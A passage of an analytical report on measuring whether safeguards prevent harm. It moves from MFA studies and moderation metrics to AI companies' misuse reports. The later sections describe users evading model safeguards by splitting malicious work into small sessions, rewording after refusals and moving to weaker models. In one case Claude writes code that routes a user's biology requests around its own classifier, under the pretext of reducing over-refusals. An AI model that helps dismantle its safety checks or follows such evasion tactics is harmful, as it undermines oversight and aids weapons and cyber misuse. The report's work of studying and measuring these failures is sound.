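The groups may also have differed in other ways. Administrators at each organisation decide who has to use multi-factor authentication, and those who require it may also be stricter about other security measures, which would exaggerate its effect. Or they may require it mainly for the accounts that attackers most want, which would understate it. The study did not match the accounts or adjust for such differences.

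A second part of the study is more convincing, although it has no comparison group. The researchers found 7,861 accounts protected by multi-factor authentication where an attacker had the correct password and tried to use it. The protection stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Someone with the right password would usually have got in without it, so its effect is fairly clear. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's app in just under 1%, so both stopped more than 98% of attacks. The researchers express this small difference as text messages being 40.8% less effective than the app.

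Microsoft's *One simple action you can take to prevent 99.9 percent of attacks* (2019) presented its figure as the share of attacks that multi-factor authentication prevents. A similar figure that the company gave at a conference in 2020 was the share of compromised accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication. That share alone doesn't show how many attacks the safeguard prevents, because if only 10% of accounts had used it and it had done nothing, 90% of compromised accounts would still have lacked it.

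The study can't support an estimate precise to decimal places, but the safeguard very probably works well, because only an enormous difference between the groups could explain away even a 91% reduction.

### Holdbacks for grave harms

A holdback allows harm that the company could have stopped, usually to people who never agreed to take part. With card fraud, the harm is lost money, and a company can limit the loss. Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month, and suggests letting through perhaps one in 10,000 of the payments most certain to be fraud. It is hard to think of an acceptable number of child abuse images to let through, or of crisis messages to withhold from people who mention suicide to a chatbot.

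The objection is stronger when the harm is rare. Suppose one user in 100,000 would come to serious harm without a safeguard, and the safeguard halves that risk. A holdback of 100,000 users would have one case on average, too few to show whether the safeguard works. A holdback of ten million would have about 100 cases, probably enough for a clear answer, but the safeguard would have prevented about 50 of them.

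One reply is that nobody knows whether an untested safeguard helps. In *Phishing in Organizations*, the people without training did no worse than the people with it, so the researchers hadn't withheld anything useful. Ho and colleagues add that a negative result can benefit participants, because their employer can stop wasting their time. This is a good argument for testing training pages and warnings whose effect is uncertain, but it doesn't justify switching off a filter for known abuse images, because some people would then see them.

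Companies can often compare two versions of a safeguard instead. Everyone in the Google and Ahmia studies saw a warning, and the researchers still learned which wording worked better. But this kind of study can't measure how much harm either version prevents compared with no warning. A company can measure that for a new safeguard by launching it gradually and using the people who haven't received it yet as a comparison group. This doesn't work for a safeguard that everybody already has.

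Researchers can also test safeguards against a less serious act. Umbach and colleagues describe experiments in which Prichard and colleagues set up decoy websites that appeared to offer "barely legal" pornography and showed warnings to randomly chosen visitors. Those who saw a warning about the law or about their computer being traced were more likely to leave than those who saw no warning. The experiments left nobody without protection against real abuse material, but people looking for that material may respond differently.

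None of these field studies tested an AI chatbot's safeguard on its users. Nominet lists OpenAI among the companies that show its partner charity's warnings, but gives no separate results for chatbots. The easiest trial to defend would compare two wordings of a crisis message. The company running it would need good reason to think both were safe, and would have to track what happened to users afterwards, not just count clicks.

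## What studies of content moderation found

Researchers outside a platform study its moderation using the figures that platforms publish and public posts, including posts that later disappear. Stripe can let a random share of suspicious payments through, but outside researchers can't switch off a platform's moderation for a random group of users.

### What platforms publish

Four figures appear most often in platforms' transparency reports:

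| Figure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | Number of posts, comments or accounts the platform acted on | Violations it missed, and how many people saw the content first |
| Proactive rate | Items acted on before a user reported them ÷ all items acted on | The same, and how long detection took |
| Prevalence | Views of content that breaks a particular rule ÷ all views | How much harm each view did, and how many there would have been without moderation |
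| Violative view rate | Views of content that breaks any rule ÷ all views | The same, and which rules the content broke |

The first figure combines different responses. Meta's *Content actioned* explains that an action can mean removing a post, covering a photo with a warning or disabling an account. Meta cautions against using the total to measure how well it finds violations. *Platform Transparency Reports*, a review by the US anti-hate group ADL, calls such totals "numerators without denominators". Its example is the 750,000 pieces of organised hate content that Facebook acted on in the third quarter of 2023, which could be nearly all such content or a small fraction of it.

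Prevalence and the violative view rate, which YouTube introduced, both count views. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explained that views matter because a hateful post seen a million times in ten minutes does far more damage than one seen ten times in half an hour. Facebook (2019) added that prevalence includes views of content that nobody ever detected or reported. YouTube's measure covers all rules at once, so it can hide changes in the worst content, though ADL treats the two measures as comparable. For example, if spam fell from eight views in 10,000 to six while violent content doubled from one to two, the violative view rate would improve from nine to eight.

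The proactive rate is the easiest of the four to misread because it can change even when detection technology doesn't. Meta's *Proactive rate* describes an attack in which spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. If Meta spots the link before any user reports it, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards. For a platform that normally removes 10 million posts a quarter, 8 million of them before a user reports them, the attack would raise the rate from 80% to 90% (18 million of 20 million).

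Users' complaints can also raise the rate. If someone reports a whole Facebook page and Meta's reviewers find violating posts on it, Meta counts those posts as found proactively unless a user had reported them individually.

Because the denominator contains only content the platform acted on, a high proactive rate can coexist with very little enforcement. In this invented example, a million posts break the hate-speech rules each quarter, and in the second quarter the platform spends less time on users' complaints:

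| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violating posts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed before a user reported them | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| Removed after a user reported them | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Proactive rate | 95% | 97.4% |
| Share of violating posts removed | 4% | 3.9% |

The platform removes less hate speech in the second quarter, and its proactive rate improves.

### The 2021 dispute over hate speech on Facebook

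According to Culliford, in *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views*, Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020 and found about 95% of them proactively. It also published the prevalence of hate speech for the first time, at 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views.

A year later, news organisations reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed to US regulators and Congress. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, quotes a senior engineer's estimate from mid-2019 that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for just 2% of the views of hate speech that broke its rules. He thought that getting beyond 10–20% would be very difficult without a major change in strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure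 at 3–5%, and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. CNN (2021) gave two reasons from the documents, that there was too much content for human reviewers and that algorithms struggled when a post's meaning depended on its context.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021) contrasted an internal estimate of under 5% with Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found. The 94% is almost certainly the proactive rate, which is the share of *removed* hate speech that Facebook found before users did. Even the newspaper's wording suggests something else, and a listener could easily have thought that only 6% of hate speech stayed up.

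The low estimates can also be misread. Fox Business quotes them as shares of views, while CNN wrote that Facebook removed 3–5% of hate speech, which sounds like a share of posts. The two shares can differ greatly because a few posts get most of the views. The estimates also depend on how the employees counted views. If they counted only those a post received before its removal, a post that Facebook removed immediately would add nothing, and the estimate would understate how much its fastest systems removed.

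The documents also described a change like the one in the invented example. Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made the company more dependent on its AI and made the AI look more successful in public statistics.

Facebook said that reporters had taken the documents out of context. Its vice president of integrity gave the fullest reply in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), arguing that removals were the wrong thing to focus on. He said Facebook removed a post automatically only when it was confident that the post was hate speech, since a looser threshold would also catch people describing or condemning abuse. It showed doubtful posts to fewer people and stopped recommending groups and pages that were likely to break the rules. The proactive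 rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but Rosen conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred prevalence, the share of views that were of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to five in 10,000.

Rosen is right that prevalence is the better measure of what users see, and his figure is compatible with the internal estimates, since Facebook could have removed very little hate speech and still reduced views of it by ranking it lower. But prevalence counts only the views that remain after such measures. Without Facebook's safeguards, the rate might have been a hundred in 10,000 instead of five, in which case they were excellent, or it might have been six, in which case they did very little. Rosen attributed a significant portion of the fall in prevalence to better AI systems, but without a comparison group the fall can't show how large that portion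 was.

A similar argument later broke out over X, formerly Twitter. Studies found more hate speech after Elon Musk bought the company, while Musk claimed that people were seeing less of it. Tech Policy Press points out that both may be correct, because outside researchers can count hateful posts but can't measure how often users see them. X has never shared the data needed to settle the question.

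### Removals around the Capitol riot

In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) tried, without Facebook's help, to estimate what removals achieved. They studied the pages of 2,551 US news sources, from mainstream publishers to partisan influencers, in the weeks around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

Facebook didn't disclose which posts it had removed, so Goldstein and colleagues had to infer this. For an earlier study of misinformation, they had collected the pages' posts every day through CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public content, and recorded each post's engagement (its reactions, shares and top-level comments). In September 2021 they checked which posts were still available and found that 10,811 of the roughly two million published between December 14 and January 15 were gone. They treated the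 last time a post appeared in the daily collection as the time it disappeared.

They then estimated how much engagement each missing post would have received if it had stayed up. For this they used the surviving posts on the same page, and calculated how much engagement these gained on average at each age:

Prevented engagement = Σ ē(t), for all ages *t* after the post was last seen

Share prevented = prevented engagement ÷ (engagement received + prevented engagement)

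Here *ē(t)* is the average engagement that surviving posts gained at age *t*. For example, a page's surviving posts might gain an average of 800 engagements in their first 21 hours and 200 after that. If a post on that page was last seen at 21 hours with 750 engagements, its removal prevented an estimated 200 more, or 21% of the 950 it would have had. The researchers treated viral posts, those with at least 14,600 engagements, separately because they follow a different curve.

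To test the method, the researchers treated 10,000 posts that were never deleted as if they had been, and compared the predictions with what happened. The predicted total was within 3.2% of the actual total for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones. Predictions for individual posts were less accurate, so the method is better suited to estimating totals.

Posts on these pages aged very quickly, with 90% of all engagement coming in the first 30 hours. In the period before the riot, the median removed post was last seen 21 hours after publication. That sounds fast, but most of the audience had already been and gone. These are the results for individual posts, leaving out 3,497 that disappeared when Facebook pages were deleted entirely:

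| Period of removal | Posts removed | Engagement received | Predicted engagement prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 14 – January 3 | 3,843 | 3.8 million | 21.2% |
| January 4–11 | 1,171 | 3.3 million | 25.8% |
| January 12–15 | 2,300 | 3.3 million | 14.9% |
| – of these, more than 30 hours after posting | 1,075 | 2.5 million | 0.6% |

On January 11 Facebook announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of people who denied that Donald Trump had lost the election. Removals then rose from about 150 a day to 575. A count of content actioned would have shown almost four times as much enforcement, but nearly half of the removed posts were more than 30 hours old, and removing them prevented almost nothing.

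The paper's abstract gives only the under-1% figure for this period, which makes the response look worse than it was. The study's totals imply that the other 1,225 removals prevented roughly 42% of predicted engagement, about twice the usual share. Facebook may have been dealing with new posts faster, or the prediction method may have worked less well in such an unusual week. The totals may not be fully reliable, because those for January 4–11 imply about 20% rather than the published 25.8%.

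Before the riot, 61 of the 3,843 removed posts (under 2%) had gone viral, and removing them accounted for about 44% of the engagement prevented. Each viral removal prevented an average of 7,289 engagements, compared with 151 for an ordinary post. Yet viral posts stayed up slightly longer than the rest. Facebook could have prevented more engagement by removing those 61 posts a few hours sooner than by removing hundreds of additional ordinary posts.

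### What the Goldstein study could not observe

Goldstein and colleagues didn't know why any particular post had disappeared, since the page's owner might have deleted it or made it private. They confirmed that one owner, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, takes down its posts about missing children once the children are found. It accounted for 185 of the removals, and those posts had a median life of 2.4 days, compared with 0.9 days for all removed posts. Removals on many unrelated pages slowed sharply 30 hours after posting, which is reasonable evidence that a common process at Facebook was responsible for most of the removals. It doesn't show which rule a post broke or whether the post was harmful.

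The removal times are also imprecise. A post last seen at 21 hours could have stayed up for almost another day and gained engagement that the researchers counted as prevented. If the post in the example had gained 80 more engagements before Facebook removed it, the removal would have prevented only 120, or 13%. The study therefore probably overstates the effect of removal for the posts in the data.

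The daily collection could also miss posts that Facebook removed within hours, and it never included posts that Facebook stopped before publication. Counting these posts would make Facebook's moderation look more effective. Facebook claimed at the time that it deleted up to 90% of violations before users were likely to see them. If Facebook had stopped one equally popular post before anyone saw it for every post in the study, the combined loss of potential engagement would have been about 61% instead of 21%. The 21.2% figure therefore covers only posts that got past Facebook's first filters, not the whole system. It also leaves out posts that Facebook kept up but showed to fewer people.

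Posts that stayed up may be a poor guide to how much engagement removed posts would have received. Posts that break the rules could be more engaging than a page's usual posts, in which case removal prevented more engagement than the researchers estimated. Preventing engagement also doesn't necessarily prevent harm, because someone who missed a removed post claiming that the election was stolen could have read the same claim in the next post.

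### Later studies of removal delay

*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with better data and called the measure "prevented dissemination". Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) gives the details. The researchers followed 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023. They checked English-language pages every six hours and Ukrainian and Russian pages every two, which let them time removals much more precisely than Goldstein and colleagues had. Removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. The typical post got half its engagement within three hours.

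The result barely changed with closer timing, in three languages and in a calmer period, which makes the earlier estimate more believable. But most of the removed posts were some kind of spam, so neither study shows much about how well Facebook limits more dangerous content. Edelson blames a mismatch between fast recommendations and slow moderation, which Facebook could reduce by slowing recommendations or speeding up moderation.

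European data allow comparisons between platforms. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, including the dates of the post and of the action. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used the records for 2024 in which platforms said they had acted because content was illegal. They estimated the average time that such content stayed up:

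| Platform | Average delay |
|---|---:|
| TikTok | 6 days |
| Facebook | 31 days |
| Instagram | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 136 days |
| YouTube | 286 days |

The ranking has limited value because copyright violations, with an average delay of 276 days, made up about 92% of YouTube's records. For hate speech, the average delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. Platforms also class more than 99% of the content they moderate as breaking their own terms, without deciding whether it is illegal, so these records cover a small and possibly unusual part of their work.

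Truong and colleagues simulated a social network of about 10,000 accounts, based on real Twitter data, to find out how the delays affected users. Illegal posts spread like any others until the platform removed them, and the researchers compared the results with a network without removals. With an average delay of under nine hours, removal cut illegal content by 95–100%. With a delay of one day, it cut views of this content by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it made no significant difference to the amount of illegal content in circulation.

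In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti (2026) says this work demonstrates that even moderate delays drastically reduce the effectiveness of moderation. The delays were observed, but their effect was estimated in the simulation, which assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. That assumption is plausible for pirated films but much less so for child abuse images, which few people would share openly. Verdolotti also cites a study by Schneider and Rizoiu, which found that moderation reduces exposure to harmful content, though by amounts that vary widely between platforms.

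Most of the delay seems to come before anyone notices the content. Platforms told the EU that their median response time to complaints in 2024 was under 24 hours. A platform can therefore truthfully report that it acts within a day of a complaint, even if the average illegal post has been up for months. The database has no field for the date of detection, so researchers can't separate the time before detection from the time after it.

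The records aren't always believable. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion of them from eight platforms, covering the months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. X would rank first on reported speed because it reported a delay of exactly zero throughout, as if it had dealt with every violating post on the day it appeared. Truong and colleagues had already excluded X because its data looked suspicious.

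Tessa and colleagues looked for signs that platforms had stepped up moderation for the elections and found no meaningful change in the number or timing of actions. They acknowledge that platforms may have adapted in ways the database is not detailed enough to show. The totals can't be used to compare the platforms' efforts either. TikTok reported 646 million actions, about a thousand times as many as X's 628,000, and a difference that large must partly reflect how each company uses the database and what it counts as an action.

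### Meta's change of rules in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would search only for illegal content and serious violations, and would mostly wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. It also loosened some of its rules, including those on hateful conduct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025), published that February, reported no meaningful effect on prevalence so far.

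Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) contained the first full figures. Content actioned and the proactive rate both fell in a range of policy areas. Meta argued that Facebook's moderation had become more accurate, although such declines are usually read as a sign that a platform has become less safe. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, and said it had since halved mistakes in the United States by turning off unreliable systems and requiring more confidence before removing content. It also said that prevalence was largely unchanged for most types of violation.

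If Meta means the number of mistakes, it could halve that number by removing fewer posts, without judging them any more accurately. A company that makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 removals and later 75 in 500 has halved its mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. Meta's changes may well have improved accuracy too, but the evidence for that would be a drop in the share of removals that were wrong.

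Meta reported two exceptions to the stable prevalence, both on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The company called both increases small, though the second is a rise of roughly 40%. It attributed the second increase to more people sharing such content and to its own efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes, so it accepted that lighter enforcement had let through some additional violent content.

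SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that the new prevalence figures can't be compared with the old ones because Meta now measures prevalence against looser rules. It also argues that prevalence will look lower because Meta's systems are searching for fewer violations. This second argument is weak because reviewers estimate prevalence by labelling a sample of what people viewed, so they should find a violating post in the sample whether or not any system had flagged it.

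The objection about rules is much stronger. Suppose that hate speech, as defined by the old rules, rose from five views in every 10,000 to eight, and that the new rules permit three of those eight. Meta would still publish a prevalence of five in 10,000 and could accurately describe it as unchanged. This is a serious problem for the hate speech figures, because Meta rewrote those rules. It affects the reported rise in violent content only if Meta also narrowed that definition, in which case the true rise was larger.

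In *Corrections and adjustments*, its log of changes to its methods, Meta compared figures for late 2022 under an old and a new method after a change that affected the proactive rate. To make a similar comparison for hate speech, reviewers would label the same sample of views twice, once under the 2024 rules and once under the 2025 rules.

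## What AI companies report about misuse they stopped

Most figures that AI companies publish about misuse count only the companies' own actions, whereas Meta's prevalence figures, though limited, estimate what its safeguards missed. Anthropic counts banned accounts, while OpenAI (2025) counts networks, meaning groups of accounts behind one operation. By October 2025, OpenAI had "disrupted and reported" more than 40 networks since its first threat report in February 2024. Google (2026) describes disabling accounts "in order to disrupt malicious activity".

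Google has also made one cautious claim of prevention. Its researchers found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which attacks a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and believed the attacker had developed it with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google wrote that finding the exploit "may have prevented" this. Google couldn't be certain, because the exploit might have failed or someone else might have found it in time.

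| Company | Figure | What it counts | Stage it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.4 million, January–June 2026 | Accounts banned for breaking any of its rules | After detection, and possibly after the user got what he wanted |
| Anthropic | 832, March 2025 – March 2026 | Accounts banned for cyber misuse that the company then studied | The same |
| Anthropic | 15,079, January–June 2026 | Child-safety reports sent to a US clearinghouse | Detection and referral |
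| OpenAI | More than 40, February 2024 – October 2025 | Networks it banned and wrote about | After detection, at any point in an operation |
| Google | One planned attack | An exploit it found before wide use | Before the harm, if the attack would have worked |

Some cases in threat reports fall outside the reach of the company's own safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations of break-ins at other organisations as well as on activity in Gemini, Google's AI model. The November 2026 edition also covers misuse of non-Google tools, which Gemini's safeguards could not have stopped.

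### Why Anthropic's bans rose sixteenfold

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million a year later, more than sixteen times as many. The company may have had more users, attracted more fraud or become better at finding it. In 2025 it described the figure as covering breaches of its Usage Policy, the rules on harmful use, but in 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If the 2025 figure left out bans under those other rules, part of the rise comes from counting more kinds of bans.

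Appeals have also succeeded more often. Anthropic reports that it reversed about 2.9% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2025, 3.3% in the second half, and 10.6% in the first half of 2026. More of the new bans may have been mistakes, though the people who appealed may also have had better cases.

A single organisation can account for thousands of bans. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes several Chinese AI companies that secretly collected Claude's answers to train their own models. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic's ban total would include every account, but OpenAI would probably count the whole campaign as one network.

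Counting networks is closer to counting attempts, and an attacker can't inflate the total just by opening more accounts. But OpenAI's total of more than 40 networks in 20 months covers only operations it chose to write about, so more than two groups a month may have misused ChatGPT. Similarly, Anthropic's 832 accounts include only those it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so they can't show what undetected attackers do.

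### "Disrupted", "blocked" and "exploited"

News organisations described the September report very differently. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "blocked each of the malicious activities it identified". Two days later, in the Axios article *Anthropic report*, Basu (2026) listed five ways Claude "was exploited" for war, spying and repression.

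Anthropic used the word "disrupted". The section on weapons defines this as banning every account Anthropic could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page about the team's methods, describes the bans more narrowly, as a way "to cut off access to Claude".

Anthropic reported that a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline and without Claude. The ban took away a capable assistant, but the group could still design weapons.

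A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local computers with a local AI model. Anthropic lists this case among those it disrupted, but acknowledges that banning the consultant did "not affect the deployed product".

"Blocked" is therefore inaccurate for many of the cases. "Exploited" describes these two more accurately, but alone it omits the requests that Claude refused.

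### When the company acted

Anthropic doesn't give a full timeline for every case, but it usually describes what the actors had achieved. This is a selection:

| When Anthropic acted | Case | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before Claude helped with the request | Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | A classifier had blocked every exchange about the application |
| During the activity | Commercial surveillance of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Claude had sorted users by location and politics, but the project was still a pilot |
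| During the activity | Russian attack drones | The developers had tested their software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
| During the activity | Rockets in Yemen | The group had carried out its apparently failed test |
| After harm outside | Russian espionage | Spies had copied mailboxes and more than 300,000 national identity records |
| After harm outside | Data theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | They had taken more than a terabyte of data from one company alone |
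| After harm outside | A French-speaking hacktivist | He or she had got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| After harm outside | Fake dating apps | At least 25,000 people had talked to AI personas within two weeks |

Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025 belongs in the last group because some of the intrusions had succeeded before the company closed the accounts. Closing them also did not eliminate the method of running automated attacks, which by September 2026 Anthropic had found among every type of attacker it investigated.

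This is partly because attacks can happen quickly. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers stole data in bulk within hours of first getting access. In another, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes even a day would finish too late to stop thefts like these, although it could still protect the next victim.

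The table can't show how often Anthropic acts in time. The company says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. An ordinary refusal is unlikely to be notable, so the report probably contains too few early blocks. It also leaves out any operation that nobody noticed, and which the company therefore did nothing about.

Anthropic reports that it disrupted a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites "early, before it could build an authentic audience". The network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, though few people seem to have read them. "Early" is a fair description if the harm comes from people reading the articles, but it could mislead readers into thinking that Anthropic stopped the articles from being published.

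### What happened after the chikungunya block

The chikungunya case comes closest to a recorded block. In May 2026 a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, and the company began a wider investigation because the work was planned for a military research institute.

The requests came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American AI models from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models and added an automated test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for these changes, because the operator had presented the task as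 a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

A dashboard would correctly record the original requests as blocked. But the block doesn't seem to have stopped the research, and it gave the operator a reason to make the platform less dependent on Claude. Anthropic might still have slowed the work down if the other models were worse at it.

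The Associated Press headline was about biological misuse in particular, and the chikungunya requests are a good fit for "blocked". They were one of five biological cases:

- A researcher planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Because classifiers guarded the stronger models, the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest and exchanged thousands of messages with them.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in roughly an hour. The classifier didn't intervene because the work aimed to weaken the virus.
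- Two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead "largely unimpeded". Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds.

The bird flu case is reasonable evidence that a safeguard can reduce harm even when it doesn't stop the user. Anthropic judges that the weak models gave mostly clerical help and that a stronger one would have helped much more. This is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible because in earlier tests, models of that generation had performed well below expert level in biology.

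Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Their research could also lead to vaccines or painkillers, so a more thorough block might have prevented a weapon, delayed a treatment or done neither.

### Refusals and rewording

Many of the September cases involve partial refusals. A Russian-speaking operator who produced propaganda in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In Malaysia, the people behind an election manipulation platform negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one of their documents as political defamation.

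Both refusals may have done some good. An article that names nobody is less likely to get a particular person arrested. But counting refusals would mean treating each one as a complete success, even though the operators kept using Claude for the same campaigns.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, in which ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that investigators found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described. ChatGPT did not help plan the campaign, but the wider effort appears to have continued without it.

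Attackers can also break a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but that its safeguards worked less well once the developer split the work into smaller sessions. The 90% refusal rate is a poor measure of how much of the malware Claude helped write, because the developer didn't need the openly malicious requests to succeed.

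Stronger safeguards sometimes make an attacker give up on a particular model. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable but abandoned the attempt because its safeguards were too much of an obstacle. They moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Fable's safeguards worked, and the evidence for this is unusually good because investigators could see why the staff switched. It is much less clear whether the safeguards reduced the total amount that Zhipu extracted.

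### Uplift and reach

Anthropic tries to judge what it calls uplift, which is how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without AI. Estimating uplift requires comparing what happened with what the same attacker would have done without AI, whereas estimating prevention requires comparing it with what the same attempt would have led to without the safeguard.

Uplift limits how much harm a ban can prevent by taking Claude away. Suppose a gang breaks into 30 companies a month with Claude and could break into 10 without it. If Anthropic bans the gang after a month, the ban will prevent at most 20 break-ins the following month, and none if the gang finds an equally good model. It comes too late to help the first 30 companies. A police raid based on Anthropic's evidence could prevent more, because it might also stop the other 10 break-ins.

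In 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. If so, a ban would slow many operations without ending them. Anthropic's 2026 cases suggest that AI now makes attackers much faster, with individuals running campaigns that used to need a team. Losing access may therefore hinder an attacker more than it did before.

For influence operations, Anthropic also estimates how far the content spread. It uses the Breakout Scale, which has six categories, from content confined to one community on one platform up to very wide public exposure. Anthropic describes nine operations and rates eight of them:

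| Category | Operations |
|---|---:|
| One | 1 |
| Two | 3 |
| Three | 3 |
| Four | 1 |

How far each operation's material spread is much more informative than the number of accounts banned, because it shows what happened outside Claude. The most successful operation broadcast its material every day on a radio station in the Central African Republic. The least successful, a batch of fake grassroots posts in Kenya, reached no real audience that Anthropic could find.

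But a low category isn't evidence that the ban worked. Anthropic notes that influence operations often fail to find a real audience, and most of the content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. If the Kenyan campaign would have failed anyway, banning its author prevented very little. The company also usually can't see what happens to content after it leaves Claude. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows one way to trace it, matching an AI-edited picture of a data centre to a post on X from an account that was probably fake, but such a match establishes only that the picture was posted.

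### 1.5 million child-safety reports

The most serious misreading of AI safety figures so far concerned child abuse images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where online companies in the United States report suspected abuse material, and makes the reports available to the police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, none of which contained information that anyone could act on.

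The confusion began in July 2025, when the New York Times published a count of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding the internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports. Readers naturally assumed that people were using AI to produce abuse images on a huge scale, and perhaps that Amazon's models were especially bad at refusing such requests. The press release for a US Senate bill repeated the claim that AI-generated material had proliferated.

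Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, wrote to NCMEC in January 2026, after Bloomberg had found out what Amazon was reporting. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traced the mistake to a single checkbox on the CyberTipline form, labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical instructions defined the box as meaning a file believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it when a user typed a request for abuse material, when someone uploaded a known abuse image as part of a prompt, or when they found such an image in training data.

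All of Amazon's reports were about training data. Before training its models, the company compared billions of files from the public web with a database of known abuse images. The comparison uses *hashes*, short codes calculated from each file that serve as fingerprints. An exact hash matches only identical copies. Other kinds of hash also match resized or slightly altered copies, so the company has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

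A match of this kind is evidence about an existing picture on the web. It doesn't show that AI made the picture or that anyone tried to misuse an Amazon product. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. Amazon made 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, so at least 78% of them did not involve such material.

Most of them turned out not to involve abuse material at all. Amazon had said that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Amazon later published the results of a human review of the whole year's reports:

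| | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Possible matches in training data | 1,098,047 |
| Verified abuse material | 4,376 |
| False positives, which Amazon retracted | 1,093,671 |

The matching software's precision was 0.4%, or about 250 false matches for every real one. If Amazon scanned two billion files, the software wrongly flagged only about one in every 1,800. Precision was still low because abuse images were so rare among the files.

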